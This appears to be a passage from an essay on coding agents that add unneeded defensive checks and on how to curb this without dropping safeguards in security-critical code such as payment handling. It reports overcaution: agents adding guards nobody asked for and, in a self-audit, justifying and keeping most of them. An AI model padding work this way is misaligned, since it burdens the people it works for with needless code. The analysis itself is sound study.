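The evidence for the first step is mixed, so the wording of the questions may matter. Fact-by-fact checking helped a judge find omissions in clinical notes but made it worse at finding false content, which is a reason to search for additions separately. For reviews by Opus 5, Anthropic's guide suggests asking for every finding and filtering them in a second pass, because the model may take an instruction to report only serious problems literally and report fewer. Reviewers could likewise list all faults first and decide the penalties later.

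The third step needs an independent check, because agents can find a reason for most of what they write. In the self-audit, they kept 64.5% of the unneeded blocks even after having to justify each one.

### Code where a missing check is very costly

The main objection to all these remedies is that an agent told to show restraint will sometimes leave out a safeguard that matters. In security-critical code, one missing check may do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary ones. By the threshold formula, the agent should then add checks even if nearly all of them turn out to be useless.

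The available experiments do little to address this objection. The preservation clause raised the pass rate, but tests rarely include attacks, so the models could have dropped security checks and still passed. Test-based pruning is the most dangerous remedy here because it removes whatever the tests don't cover.

Attackers also make the probability hard to estimate. An input that no ordinary customer would enter becomes likely once someone is trying to break in. The LessWrong post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* describes a programmer telling an agent to assume that data exists when the agent is "fairly certain" it should. That instruction may be sensible for a script that its author watches, but it is too loose for code that handles payments or passwords.

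Anthropic's sample instruction is more careful because it keeps validation for user input and data from outside services. Its advice to trust internal code could still cause failures, since the blank fields behind the Google Cloud outage reached the program through Google's own systems.

A project can set different rules for different parts of its code. OpenAI's Codex agent reads instruction files from each folder on the path to its working folder, and files in deeper folders override earlier ones. The shop could ask for small patches in general and for thorough validation in its payments folder. Reviewers of that folder would then use a higher estimate of the harm from omissions and penalize omissions more heavily.

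The second step of the protocol would also need to change for sensitive code. A reviewer may know that two simultaneous requests could withdraw the same money twice but be unable to reproduce the bug. A plausible explanation of who could send what input, and which line of code it would reach, should be enough.

Even where extra checks are justified, fallbacks can be dangerous. Suppose a function calls another service to check whether a customer may see an order. If that service fails and the function returns "yes" by default, the fallback has created a security hole. Returning "no" or raising an error protects the order, but stopping with an error isn't always safe either, as the Google outage showed. An agent working on such code needs to know what should happen when a check fails, and a general request for caution or restraint doesn't specify that.
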